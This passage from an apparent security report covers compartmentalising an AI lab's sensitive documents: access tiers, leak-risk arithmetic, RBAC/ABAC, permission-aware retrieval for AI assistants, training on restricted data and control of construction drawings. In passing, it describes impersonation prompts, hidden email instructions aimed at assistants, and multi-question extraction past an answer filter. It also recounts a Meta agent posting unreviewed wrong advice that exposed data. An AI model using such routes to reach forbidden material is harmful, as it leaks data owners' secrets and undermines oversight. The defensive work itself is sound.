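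At ISL2, only the storage team can open the folder. Marsh asks her manager, who asks the head of storage. The head of storage replies, "One switch at a time, and wait 30 minutes before the next." A thief who gets into Marsh's account would find that reply but not the design. However, nothing prevents the head of storage from attaching the whole file when busy.

At ISL3, the design belongs to the HERON compartment, and Marsh's team has its own compartment, BRACKEN. HERON's owner approves the request. A HERON reader writes the answer as a sanitised summary and sends it through a channel that logs the transfer and tags the summary with its origin. Because nothing has passed from HERON to BRACKEN before, the monitoring system raises an alert. That alert is a nuisance for one question about switches, but if an employee asked six compartments for one harmless fact each, the log might be the only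 place where anyone could see the facts accumulating.

At ISL4 two HERON staff have to approve. The summary carries a hidden mark unique to Marsh, so the lab can trace a leaked copy to her. A guarded transfer system re-encrypts the summary from HERON's keys to BRACKEN's. When Marsh copies the answer into her maintenance plan, her computer tags the plan as well and limits where she can send it. If a contractor is doing the work, she has to make another request to share the plan with him.

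At ISL5, Marsh doesn't know who works in HERON. She applies through an office whose staff are allowed to see who is asking but not the technical content. Two HERON staff write the summary inside their own building, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then take it on a removable drive to a handover point, and staff wipe the drive afterwards.

Marsh receives the same sentence at every level from ISL2 upwards. The extra steps at higher levels make it more certain that Marsh receives nothing else and that the lab can later find out who received what. These scenarios are illustrations rather than trials, so they provide no evidence of how long each step takes or how often it works.

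HERON's owner could avoid the procedure for predictable questions like this one by publishing a short sheet of operating limits, such as how many switches can be off and for how long. The owner would first have to check that the limits don't reveal the layout when combined with other documents.

### How much a shorter list helps

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a lab gains by cutting the number of readers. Suppose each reader has the same chance *p* of leaking a document in a given year, whether through a stolen account, carelessness or intent. The chance that one reader does not leak it is 1 − *p*. If readers are independent of one another, the chance that none of *n* readers leaks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

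1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1 per cent a year, a document with 2,000 readers has an 86 per cent chance of leaking within the year. With 40 readers the chance is 4 per cent. The value of *p* is a guess, so it makes sense to try other values.

| Chance that one reader leaks in a year | 2,000 readers | 40 readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 4% |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 33% |

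Shortening the list of readers helps in every row, but in the last row even 40 readers is too many for a document that would lead a thief to the weights. The lab would also have to make each reader less likely to leak it.

The formula assumes that readers are exposed independently, but one event, such as a break-in at the lab's login system, could expose many at once. If the chance of such a break-in is 2 per cent a year, the formula becomes 1 − 0.98 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a *p* of 0.1 per cent, the risk for 2,000 readers rises only from 86 to 87 per cent, but for 40 readers it rises from 4 to 6 per cent. The risk can't fall below 2 per cent, however short the list is. A lab with short lists therefore gains more from securing the login system than a lab with long ones.

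Attackers who learn that only 40 people can read the storage design may put all their effort into those 40. If that raised *p* from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the annual risk would be 33 per cent, which is still well below 86 per cent but far above 4 per cent. This is a good reason to treat the authorisation list as a sensitive document.

Compartments limit what each leak exposes, but they don't make leaks rarer across the whole lab. If the lab divides 2,000 employees into 50 compartments with 40 readers each, each leak exposes only one of the 50 compartments. But 2,000 people could still leak something, so the chance of a leak somewhere is still 86 per cent.

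### People who belong to every compartment

That gain depends on the compartments having different readers. Suppose the same ten people are among the 40 readers of every compartment. Each list still has 40 names, so the 4 per cent figure for each compartment doesn't change, and an owner who looks only at his own list won't notice the overlap.

The chance that at least one of those ten leaks something in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent, and over ten years it is nearly 10 per cent. Any one of them could expose all 50 compartments. If nobody were on more than one list, an attacker would need at least 50 separate leaks to get the same material. The ten are fewer than 1 per cent of the 1,510 people on the lists but hold a quarter of the 2,000 places, so an attacker who knew this would target them first.

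The people with access to the most compartments tend to be executives and their assistants, senior security staff, and the administrators who run the document system. An AI assistant that can search every compartment has similarly broad access. Most of these people got their access for convenience and could do their jobs with less. For example, executives can work from summaries, and administrators can maintain a file store without holding the decryption keys. The lab can find unneeded access by counting how many compartments each person belongs to and asking those with the most to justify each one.

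Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out this kind of overlap in the top compartments at ISL5, and at ISL4 they want no insider to be able to collect the full set. They concede that the ISL5 rule makes AI research particularly difficult, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Reliability engineers have the same difficulty, since an outage in the weight store may begin in the power supply.

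### What labs have disclosed

OpenAI's use of compartments became public in July 2025 through a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI developed internal projects under "tenting", reportedly its own word for limiting a project's information to staff admitted to that project. It used the system for o1, a model it developed in 2024, and separated code, data and conversations between teams. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only staff cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space.

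One source complained to the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". If that is accurate, someone who needed one fact about a project had to be admitted to its whole tent or go without. The source added that OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to the particular things they needed. A rule about sharing the smallest sufficient extract would push a lab in the same direction, but one anonymous source is weak evidence for how the scheme worked or how much it changed.

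SiliconANGLE links the faster pace of change to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected was trained using its own models. But OpenAI described the measures as part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*. All three articles draw on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another. They also cover only algorithms and unreleased products, and there is no public information on whether OpenAI puts its floor plans and network diagrams in tents.

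The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding description of planned security measures, many of which it said were already in place. They included several clearance levels, data classification and compartments based on the type of asset, to limit the damage from attacks and reduce the risk from insiders. For model weights, Anthropic planned to grant temporary access with the fewest permissions necessary, after a written justification and another employee's approval. Those terms resemble the rules for deciding document requests, but Anthropic applied them to weights.

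In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the scope of the security standard that those measures served. The revised standard excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, whereas the earlier one had excluded only state-compromised insiders who were highly sophisticated. Anthropic no longer claimed that the standard as a whole would stop such people, though compartments can still limit what they take.

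The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July recommends "internal compartmentalization" to the whole industry, to give AI models fewer opportunities for sabotage and to prevent employees from getting round a lab's rules on using its own models. For the second purpose, the recommendation extends to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, who tend to belong to every compartment. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own. Its plan for its own AI that automates research relies more on monitoring. It intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. It also promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, so the plan doesn't show that it has abandoned compartments.

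Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) concentrates on preventing the theft or alteration of model weights. Its "Security Level 2+" builds on RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. These may include a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks for staff with sensitive access. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, identifies this level as new in the April version. At level 3, Google DeepMind may add measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone, similar to the two approvals in RAND's ISL4. These controls apply to weights, and extending them to the documents that describe the weight store would be a further step.

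Published commitments of this kind are hard to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. They found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them, and cautioned that written commitments may not match practice. The phrase "compartments based on asset type" is also vague, since it could describe a lab with two compartments or one with 50.

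### What compartments cost

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about measures that would slow work or change a lab's culture. Most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and that it would be burdensome. They differed over whether the protection justified the burden in a particular organisation, which depends largely on the value of what the lab is protecting.

That balance is different for security documents than for know-how. An AI researcher may get a better idea from seeing another team's training method, but is unlikely to get one from the guard schedule. Restricting most security documents therefore hinders research very little. It mainly hinders the people who run the systems, especially when something breaks.

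Suppose cooling fails in a server hall at three in the morning. The engineer on call needs a pipe drawing from a compartment she doesn't belong to, and its owner is asleep. Waiting until nine could ruin the machines. A lab at ISL3 can keep an approver on call for each compartment, who can admit her for four hours and review the decision the next day. An attacker might invent an emergency to get in, so a second person should first confirm the fault from the monitoring system. A lab at ISL5 can't grant this kind of emergency access, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the strict rules at that level, even when systems are down.

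Compartments also lead to duplicated work. If two halls have separate compartments, their teams may each pay for a test of the same model of door lock. Worse, one team may find and fix a fault while the other hall keeps the faulty lock. SiliconANGLE reports that tenting at OpenAI similarly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

The most serious drawback of compartments is that nobody may know enough to recognize a fault. A well-known example comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, held that workers should know only what their own jobs required. Most of those enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know what it was for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in a 1975 lecture that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and found staff storing uranium solution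 in a way that could have started a chain reaction. The staff had a limit on how much uranium to keep in one place, but they didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes a much smaller amount dangerous in solution. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics, and the plant changed its arrangements.

Feynman was a practised storyteller speaking 30 years later, so he may have embellished the details. But the mechanism he described, in which people receive a correct extract that omits the one fact that matters for their task, could easily occur at an AI lab. For example, "one switch at a time" would be bad advice to Marsh if the storage team didn't know that the facilities team was testing the backup power that week.

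Los Alamos, where the project designed the bombs, was more open. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings at which scientists could discuss problems from across the laboratory, and Groves reluctantly accepted them. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs had worked on that bomb's central mechanism, so any compartment for it would have had to include him. Stricter rules would mainly have limited what he learned about everything else.

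For most labs, the best balance is probably ISL3 compartments for Highly restricted documents and ISL2 habits for Restricted ones. This protects the documents a thief would value most without changing most engineers' daily work. A lab that expects attacks by states has reason to add separate keys, which are less inconvenient for readers than separate buildings. ISL5 is much harder to justify for documents that people need during an outage.

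Somebody also has to look for faults that cross a boundary between compartments. A lab can appoint one reviewer for each pair of compartments whose systems depend on each other, such as cooling and weight storage, to read both sets of documents and look for conflicts. Giving a small team access to every compartment would undo much of the benefit of dividing the documents. Reviewers who each see only two compartments will miss faults that involve three systems, so the lab should occasionally bring the owners together to plan for a specific failure, with each sharing only the facts relevant to that failure.

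## Enforcing access in document systems and AI assistants

Software has to enforce authorisation lists because a lab with dozens of compartments can't have a person check every attempt to open a file. The document system has to look up each reader and refuse anyone the owner hasn't approved. AI assistants make enforcement harder because they can search thousands of documents in seconds and repeat what they find to whoever asked.

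Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compiled the fullest public list of suitable controls, which they designed for protecting know-how. Researchers have measured leaks from AI assistants mostly on test systems outside the labs.

### One request from login to log entry

The diagram of the weight store belongs to the HERON compartment. Ruiz, a storage engineer whom HERON's owner has approved until 30 June, clicks on it one morning in May. A well-designed system then goes through six steps, usually in less than a second:

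1. **Identity.** The login service confirms that the request comes from Ruiz's account and that he has recently given a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a hardware key.
2. **Device.** Management software confirms that the laptop belongs to the lab, has an encrypted disk and is up to date.
3. **Role.** The staff directory lists Ruiz as a storage engineer.
4. **Attributes.** The system looks up other relevant facts, including the document's compartment, the end date of Ruiz's approval and the place he is connecting from.
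5. **Decision.** A policy engine, the program that applies the access rules, compares these facts with the rule for the document. If a fact is missing, it refuses. If it allows the request, a key service releases the decryption key and the diagram opens in a viewer with no download button.
6. **Log entry.** The system records what happened and why.

The log entry might look like this:

> 12 May, 10:14:07. Ruiz, laptop 2208, main office. Opened HERON-017, version 6, view only. Allowed under rule 12; approval ends 30 June.

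Recording the reasons lets a reviewer judge the decision months later, when Ruiz may have a different job. The system should log refusals too. Repeated refusals may mean that someone is probing the compartment, or only that the rule wrongly keeps out people who need the document.

### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control (RBAC) grants access according to a person's job role. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) applies a rule to several facts about the person, the document and the circumstances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce RBAC at ISL2 and ABAC at ISL3. For the weight-store diagram, an RBAC rule could be a single line:

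> Allow a user to open HERON-017 if the user's role is "storage engineer". Otherwise refuse.

An ABAC rule for the same diagram has more conditions:

> Allow a user to open HERON-017 if they have the role "storage engineer", have a current entry on HERON's authorisation list, are using a lab laptop that has passed its checks, and are at a lab site. Otherwise refuse.

In July, Ruiz moves to a project that stores training data. The RBAC rule would still let him open the diagram because he is still a storage engineer, but the ABAC rule denies him access because his approval ended on 30 June. The ABAC rule would also block a thief who used Ruiz's login in May from the thief's own computer, whereas the RBAC rule would not.

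A lab could get a similar result from RBAC by creating narrower roles, such as "HERON storage engineer, on site". But 12 jobs, 50 compartments and two kinds of location could produce 1,200 roles, and the lab would have to keep each one up to date. ABAC avoids this but depends on accurate facts. If HERON's owner had carelessly set the end date to December, the rule would have given Ruiz access all autumn.

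Role-based access control (RBAC) is probably good enough for most Restricted documents, where rules with more conditions would cause more mistakes than they prevented. Highly restricted documents justify the extra conditions. Before changing either kind of rule, staff can test the new version on sample requests for which they already know the right answers.

Anyone who can edit an access rule can give themselves access, so a second person must approve each change. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that public documents describe frontier labs' access controls but not who writes the policies behind them.

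### Limits on time, copying and printing

Just-in-time access is granted for one stated task and ends automatically after a set time. An on-call engineer who needs the key-recovery procedure might open a ticket, get approval and have access for four hours. If that happens six times a year, she has access for 24 hours in total, or about 0.3 per cent of the year. A thief who steals her login at any other time can't open the procedure immediately, but he could wait until she is next granted access or file a request in her name. The approver should therefore confirm each request with her by phone or in person. The time limit doesn't stop the engineer from copying the procedure while she has access.

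Encrypting each compartment with its own key protects documents from people who can reach the files without going through the access rules, such as a thief with a backup drive or an administrator who maintains the file store. They get only scrambled data unless they also obtain the key. But the system has to decrypt a document to display it, so separate keys don't protect against an authorised reader or an intruder who controls that reader's laptop.

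Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks outgoing emails, uploads and messages for protected content, and blocks or reports what it finds. It can look for classification labels, codewords or passages that match known documents. DLP works best against accidents, such as an engineer emailing the wrong file to a supplier. It is much weaker against someone who describes a protected diagram in their own words, because the software may have nothing to match.

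Labels are more useful if they stay with every copy. At ISL3, the computer's file system stores a tag with each sensitive file, and the operating system uses it to block actions such as syncing the file to an outside cloud service. ISL4 extends the tag to anything made from the file. If Ruiz exports one page of the design under the name "lunch menu", the new file is still tagged as HERON, and he can't save it to a USB stick without a logged exemption. The tag doesn't follow information that leaves the computer in another form, such as a handwritten note. It can also spread too far, as when Marsh's maintenance plan is tagged because of one harmless sentence. The lab then needs someone who can review such files and remove the tag.

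At ISL4, each reader's copy carries a hidden fingerprint that makes it traceable. These per-reader fingerprints don't prevent copying, but they may deter readers who know about them. A fingerprint identifies an account, not necessarily the culprit, so if a leaked copy carries Ruiz's fingerprint, the lab should check whether someone stole his login before accusing him. A reader can also remove the fingerprint by rewriting the text.

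Starting at ISL3, limits on printing, copying to the clipboard and screen capture stop employees from routinely pasting screenshots into chats. An employee can still photograph the screen with a phone. A visible watermark with the employee's name and the time would make the photograph easier to trace, unless the employee cropped it out. At ISL4, the lab can ban phones from certain rooms and search people as they leave, but they will still remember some of what they read.

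These controls help protect a 300-page manual, because photographing every page is slow and conspicuous. They help much less with a diagram, which someone can copy with one photograph. The main protection for a short document is therefore to limit how many people can read it, and no viewer software can substitute for that limit.

### Faults in the settings

Even good software enforces the wrong rule if somebody has set it up badly. Four faults are common in document systems generally.

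| Fault | How it arises | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Link open to anyone | An employee shares a file by link to avoid adding readers one at a time | The file opens in a browser that isn't logged in |
| Nested groups | A group with access contains other groups | More people can open the file than the owner approved |
| Inherited folder rights | Someone moves a file into a widely shared folder, or adds readers to the folder above it | The number of readers jumps with no new approvals |
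| Export into chat or tickets | An employee or a linked program posts the contents where other people can read them | A search of chat and tickets finds the document's codeword or distinctive phrases |

Anyone who has an open link to a document can view it and pass the link on. The data-labelling company Scale AI exposed client documents through such links in 2025. A lab can disable them for all documents classified above the Open level.

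Access through nested groups is harder to notice. HERON's settings page might show a single entry, "storage on-call", which the owner believes has 12 members. If someone has added a group of 85 outside technicians to it, 97 people can open the files, but the settings page looks the same. The owner needs to compare the authorisation list with a list of every individual who has access, however they got it.

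Exporting a document's text is the hardest fault to repair. Once the text is in a ticket, everyone who can read the ticket can read it, and the ticketing system may also have emailed it to them. Posting a link instead of the text keeps the document's original access rules in force, as long as the chat program doesn't display a preview.

One test catches the first three faults. The lab creates an account that belongs to no compartments, and every night a script uses it to try to open a sample of restricted files. A second script tries the same files without logging in. Any file that opens has a fault. This works better than reading the settings because it tests what a person can open, but it will miss a fault that admits only one particular group.

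### How an AI assistant finds documents

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that internal AI models, and the staff who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, model weights and security controls. It recommends that labs report what permissions their internal models have and how many people have each level of access. For document security, labs should treat an assistant or agent as another reader, one that is fast and talks to many people. An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out tasks, such as searching files or changing settings.

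An assistant usually finds documents by retrieval. Software splits the lab's documents into passages in advance and stores them in an index, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer. The sources can include company documents and live databases, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

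The search ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of whether the user is allowed to read them. Unless the lab adds a permission check, a HERON passage that closely matches the question will rank near the top for anyone who asks.

### Ten passages, three of them forbidden

Marsh, the reliability engineer outside HERON, asks the assistant what will lose its connection if she turns off switch 4 in hall 3. Seven of the ten closest passages come from maintenance documents that she may read. The other three come from HERON and describe the rack that holds the backups, the routes between copies of the weights and how to recover the encryption keys. The assistant's answer depends on where the system checks her permissions.

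| Where the check happens | What the model receives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | All ten passages | The answer may include the location of the backups |
| In the model's instructions | All ten, with an instruction to keep three secret | Secrecy depends on the model following the instruction every time |
| After the search | The seven permitted passages | No HERON text reaches the model, but it may lack useful material |
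| During the search | Ten permitted passages, including the next three best matches | No HERON text reaches the model, and it has a full set |

The system has to check a user's permissions before a document's text reaches the model, because ordinary permission rules have little control over what the model does with the text afterward. Checking the user's identity at login is not enough, so the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that check permissions again before passing text to the model.

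A language model also should not decide who may read what. *ARBITER* (2025) tested one as a filter for role-based access and reported 85 per cent accuracy on synthetic data. If a filter had an 85 per cent chance of blocking each forbidden passage, and its mistakes were independent, it would block all three passages forbidden to Marsh with a probability of 0.85³, or 61 per cent, and let at least one through in the other 39 per cent of cases. This estimate is rough because the reported accuracy covers permitted requests as well as forbidden ones. An ordinary program that looks Marsh up on HERON's list would block all three every time, provided the list was correct.

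Filtering the assistant's answers is also unreliable. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that blocked answers repeating short runs of words from the source. The guard stopped all copying of longer passages, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from one model. A fact such as a rack number is just as useful to a thief when it is paraphrased. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and found that only 17.8 per cent mainly measured whether protected content got out. A vendor that calls its assistant "protected" may therefore mean something other than that it prevents leaks.

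### Measured leaks, with and without a check

*Securing the Agent*, by Arceo and Narsing (2026) of the software company Red Hat, provides the clearest comparison. They created 300 synthetic documents, split equally between finance, engineering and legal departments sharing one system. In each configuration, they asked 300 questions designed to bring up another department's documents. Without a permission check, 98 to 100 per cent of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none under an attribute-based access control (ABAC) check.

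They also tried 90 prompts written to trick the assistant, for example by impersonating someone with more authority. Without the check, 62 to 80 per cent of these prompts retrieved forbidden passages, depending on the configuration. With the check, none did, because the wording of a prompt can't change the permissions that the search applies. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, which users wouldn't notice because they already wait several seconds for an answer.

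Some of this result was inevitable, because a search that ignores permissions will return forbidden documents on the same topic. Arceo and Narsing were also testing software that implements their own design, and their guarantee assumes that every document's owner is recorded correctly. A real lab with nested groups and mislabelled files would probably leak something even with the check in place. Still, the experiment shows that a conventional access rule works for AI retrieval and adds very little time.

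The same experiments show why it is better to filter during the search than after it. Filtering afterwards blocked every forbidden passage but often left too few permitted ones. The search put all the right passages in its top five when the collection held 100, but found only 0.2 per cent of them when it held 50,000, because other departments' passages had taken the top places before the filter ran. An engineer might conclude that a safety procedure didn't exist when the assistant had failed to retrieve it.

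Filtering results after a search can also reveal something about the hidden records to a user who is allowed to run detailed searches. Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed this for several widely used databases in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*. For Highly restricted documents, the safest design is to give each compartment a separate index that only its readers can search. HERON's readers would have to search in two places, but this minor inconvenience would keep the weight-store design out of everyone else's searches.

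Checking only the user's permissions is not enough if other people will read the answer. If Ruiz asks the assistant to draft a reply to Marsh, it could use his permissions to put HERON text into an email to her. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) warns that the sender of an email could exploit this by hiding instructions in it for the recipient's assistant. The paper concludes that the system should use only documents that everyone in the exchange may read, which in a 30-member chat channel means all 30 members.

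Permission checks don't stop an assistant from combining documents that an employee may read into a more sensitive fact. An employee with access to both the list of machine locations and the register of what each machine does can ask "Which racks hold backups?", and the assistant can compare the two without the employee having to think of it. Before letting employees use an assistant on a large collection, the lab should use an ordinary employee's account to ask it for the facts that the classification guide marks Highly restricted. If it answers correctly, the lab still has to separate the information it combined so that ordinary employees can't read all of it.

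### Old indexes, saved summaries and powerful accounts

The review *SoK* (2026) points out that people write sensitive details in files without realising that an assistant will later index them. It also warns that weak settings on the index's database can expose passages directly to unauthorised staff. The index therefore needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive document in it.

Stale permissions also cause leaks. Many systems copy each document's list of readers into the index only when they update the index. If the update runs at 2 a.m. each night and HERON's owner removes Ruiz at 10 a.m., the document system will refuse him at once, but the assistant will keep using HERON to answer his questions for another 16 hours. Checking his permissions each time he asks a question prevents this.

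Deleted documents can also persist, because some indexes mark a deleted entry as unavailable without erasing it. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers partly reconstructed text from such entries. The reconstructed text scored 0.207 for overlap with the original wording, where 1 is a perfect match, and the score fell to zero when the system changed its encryption keys. To reconstruct text this way, an attacker would need access to the index itself, not just to the assistant. A lab should rebuild the index after removing a Highly restricted document that was added by mistake.

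A cached summary is one that the system saves so that it doesn't have to write it again. If the assistant summarises the weight-store design for Ruiz and saves the result as an ordinary note, it may later show that note to Marsh. The summary should have the highest label of any document used to write it and be available only to people who may read all those documents. Arceo and Narsing point out that text retrieved early in a long conversation also remains available later, so the system should check permissions again at every turn.

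Service accounts, which are logins that belong to programs, can cause the largest leaks. They often have access to everything because that is the easiest way to make the program work. When an agent uses one to fetch a document for Marsh, the document system checks the agent's permissions instead of hers, so she can read HERON by asking the agent for it.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this kind of fault in a service that lets several agents store and share records. The researchers used a key that covered a whole customer account and didn't identify a particular agent. They requested 164 records that should have been out of reach and received all of them. The service also failed to enforce narrower limits within an account when someone requested a record by its identifier. The fault was in one route to the records, and the operator fixed it the day after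 the test. A lab should test every route to a document, not only the search box.

The usual remedy is for the agent to pass on the user's identity, so that the document system can apply that user's permissions. Some agents run overnight with no user present, for example to check how full the backup drives are. Such an agent needs its own account, a named person responsible for it and an entry with an end date on the authorisation list. The people who read its reports also need permission to see what is in them.

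Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that ISL4 bar developers who handle sensitive know-how from using AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. A frontier lab can comply by running its own model in-house, but that model could still show sensitive documents to employees who aren't authorized to see them.

### The incident at Meta

Meta has confirmed an internal incident involving an AI agent and restricted company data. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an agent to help with it. The agent posted an answer without first showing the colleague a draft, according to Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta*. The answer was wrong, but the employee who had asked followed it, which made large amounts of company and user data visible to engineers who had no permission to see it.

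The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, and told *The Guardian* that "no user data was mishandled", according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. A spokesperson told *The Verge* that the employee knew the answer came from an automated system and that more checking would have prevented the incident, as The News International's *AI gone wrong?* reports. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the incident. The other accounts rely heavily on its report and don't explain exactly what the employee changed.

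Permission-aware retrieval probably wouldn't have prevented this incident. According to the published account, the agent gave bad advice to a person who had enough authority to expose the restricted data, but didn't fetch the data itself. Requiring a second person to approve any change that opens data to a large group would have been more likely to prevent it, provided the approver checked the change themselves instead of asking the same agent whether it was safe.

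### Training a model on the documents

Retrieval keeps each document separate, so the system can include it for Ruiz and leave it out for Marsh. Training a model on the documents removes that option, because training repeatedly adjusts the same weights and mixes what the model learns from one document with everything else. The weights contain no separate HERON section that the lab could switch off when Marsh asks a question. If HERON's owner later removes Ruiz from the list, the lab can't remove the compartment's contents from only his copy of the model.

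Other controls can't restore the distinction between users who may read a training document and those who may not. Bhatt and colleagues explain that data loss prevention (DLP) software can't tell whether an answer came from training documents the user wasn't allowed to read. The model may also paraphrase those documents. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit what a model learns from any single record, but sensitive facts about a company are often spread across many related records. Bhatt and colleagues argue that adding enough noise to hide all of those records would make the model useless.

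One strict solution is to let people use a model trained on sensitive documents only if they may read every document in the training set. Suppose a lab trains a model on a network diagram that 120 people may read, a weight-store design that 40 may read and a key-recovery procedure that 15 may read. If only nine people may read all three, only those nine may use the model. The lab can admit more users by training on fewer documents.

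Microsoft, where Bhatt and colleagues work, offers a version of this method in its Copilot Tuning product. The software looks for a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. Finding the largest such combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of people and documents grows, so the software uses a shortcut. It takes each distinct list of readers, finds all the documents those readers share, and picks the combination that covers the most.

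RAND's rule, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set at ISL2, is that labs should not indiscriminately train models on highly sensitive know-how if outsiders will see the models' outputs. Any such training needs an explicit risk review. The resulting model must stay within the same security boundary as the documents, and its outputs must not make the know-how meaningfully easier to leak.

How much RAND's rule protects depends on what the lab treats as the boundary. If the boundary is the whole company, a model trained on HERON's documents could answer any employee's questions about them, and the compartment would be pointless. A lab that applies the rule to security documents should therefore treat each compartment as its own boundary, which makes the rule similar to the one Bhatt and colleagues propose.

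A lab has little reason to train a model on most security documents. Guard schedules and network diagrams change often, and a model trained on them in March would still give March's answers in June. With retrieval, the owner only has to replace the file and update the index. The greater risk is training on these documents by accident, because chat messages, tickets and wiki pages are convenient training material and often contain pasted extracts. Filtering by classification label before training removes the official copies but misses extracts that have lost their labels. The lab should also search the training data for compartment codewords and distinctive phrases from its most sensitive documents, and exclude any source that contains them.

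## Controlling facility layouts and construction drawings

Document software can enforce a lab's rules only on files that the lab controls, and most drawings of a data centre start on other organisations' computers. An architect draws the floor plans. The electricity utility needs to know how much power the site will need, the chiller manufacturer needs the heat load, and the permit office needs to see the fire exits. If the lab rents the building, the landlord already has the drawings when the lab moves in and will keep them after it leaves.

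Building one secure room can involve a dozen trades. US intelligence staff handle their most sensitive material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists parts of a building that the work could affect, including walls, generators, chillers, plumbing, fire suppression, load-bearing structure and cameras. Each may need its own contractor, and each contractor has its own suppliers.

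Layouts are harder to control because a developer usually has to apply for grid power and planning permission long before the site has guards or a security manager. By then the developer may have emailed early layouts to several bidders, and the firms that lost the contract have little reason to delete them.

### The US government's method for secure rooms

US intelligence agencies have the same problem whenever they hire builders for a SCIF, and their rules are public. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the policy, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives builders instructions for carrying it out. Most of the instructions concern walls, doors and alarms, but they also call for security planning before anyone designs the building, orders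 materials or signs contracts.

An accrediting official decides whether the finished room may hold intelligence, and a site security manager oversees security during the work. Before the agency awards the building contract, the manager writes a construction security plan and the official approves it. The suggested plan covers 16 items, including the neighbours on all six sides of the room, the building materials, the workers and the guards.

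Item k is "Control of Construction Plans and Documents". The manager has to describe how the project will handle and protect them, and everyone must then follow that description. The template gives no model answer. For a lab's server hall, the entry might read:

The lab keeps the full building model on its own server, and only the five people named in annex 2 can open it. The site security manager approves a separate extract for each trade. Contractors view extracts on the lab's tablets and sign for every print. Each contractor returns its drawings before the lab makes the final payment.

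Alarm drawings get extra protection. The accrediting official decides who may see the technical drawings, installation instructions and specifications for the intrusion alarms, and the plan records that decision. The official also decides how to protect storage devices that hold details of the alarm equipment. A lab could easily overlook these devices, since a visiting alarm technician may carry the whole wiring layout on a laptop.

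The site security manager can't work under the general contractor's contract, because that would create a conflict of interest. The manager inspects the site throughout construction and reports any breach of the plan to the official within three business days. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by secure-facility designers at the engineering firm AECOM, recommends including the manager in meetings, correspondence and design reviews. Its list of items for the plan still includes control of plans and documents.

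They also tell builders to "build to the drawings" rather than to ICD 705. The drawings then have to specify every wall and door in enough detail that a builder who has never read the directive can build the room correctly. But anyone who steals the drawings learns exactly how each wall is made.

The specifications also warn about linking threat information to a facility's location, in discussions as well as documents. US agencies use classified lists that rate the threat in different places. A planning document that gives both a SCIF's city and the city's threat rating normally has the same classification as the list, even if the location alone is less sensitive.

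A lab's equivalent might be a risk assessment in which the security team names a site and says they expect thieves to get in through the cleaning company. The architect needs only the resulting requirement, such as a cleaners' entrance that doesn't connect to the server hall. The lab can keep the assessment in a separate file that identifies the site by codeword. The construction security plan also combines weaknesses with an address, so it needs at least as much protection as the drawings.

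### Which parts suit a commercial data centre

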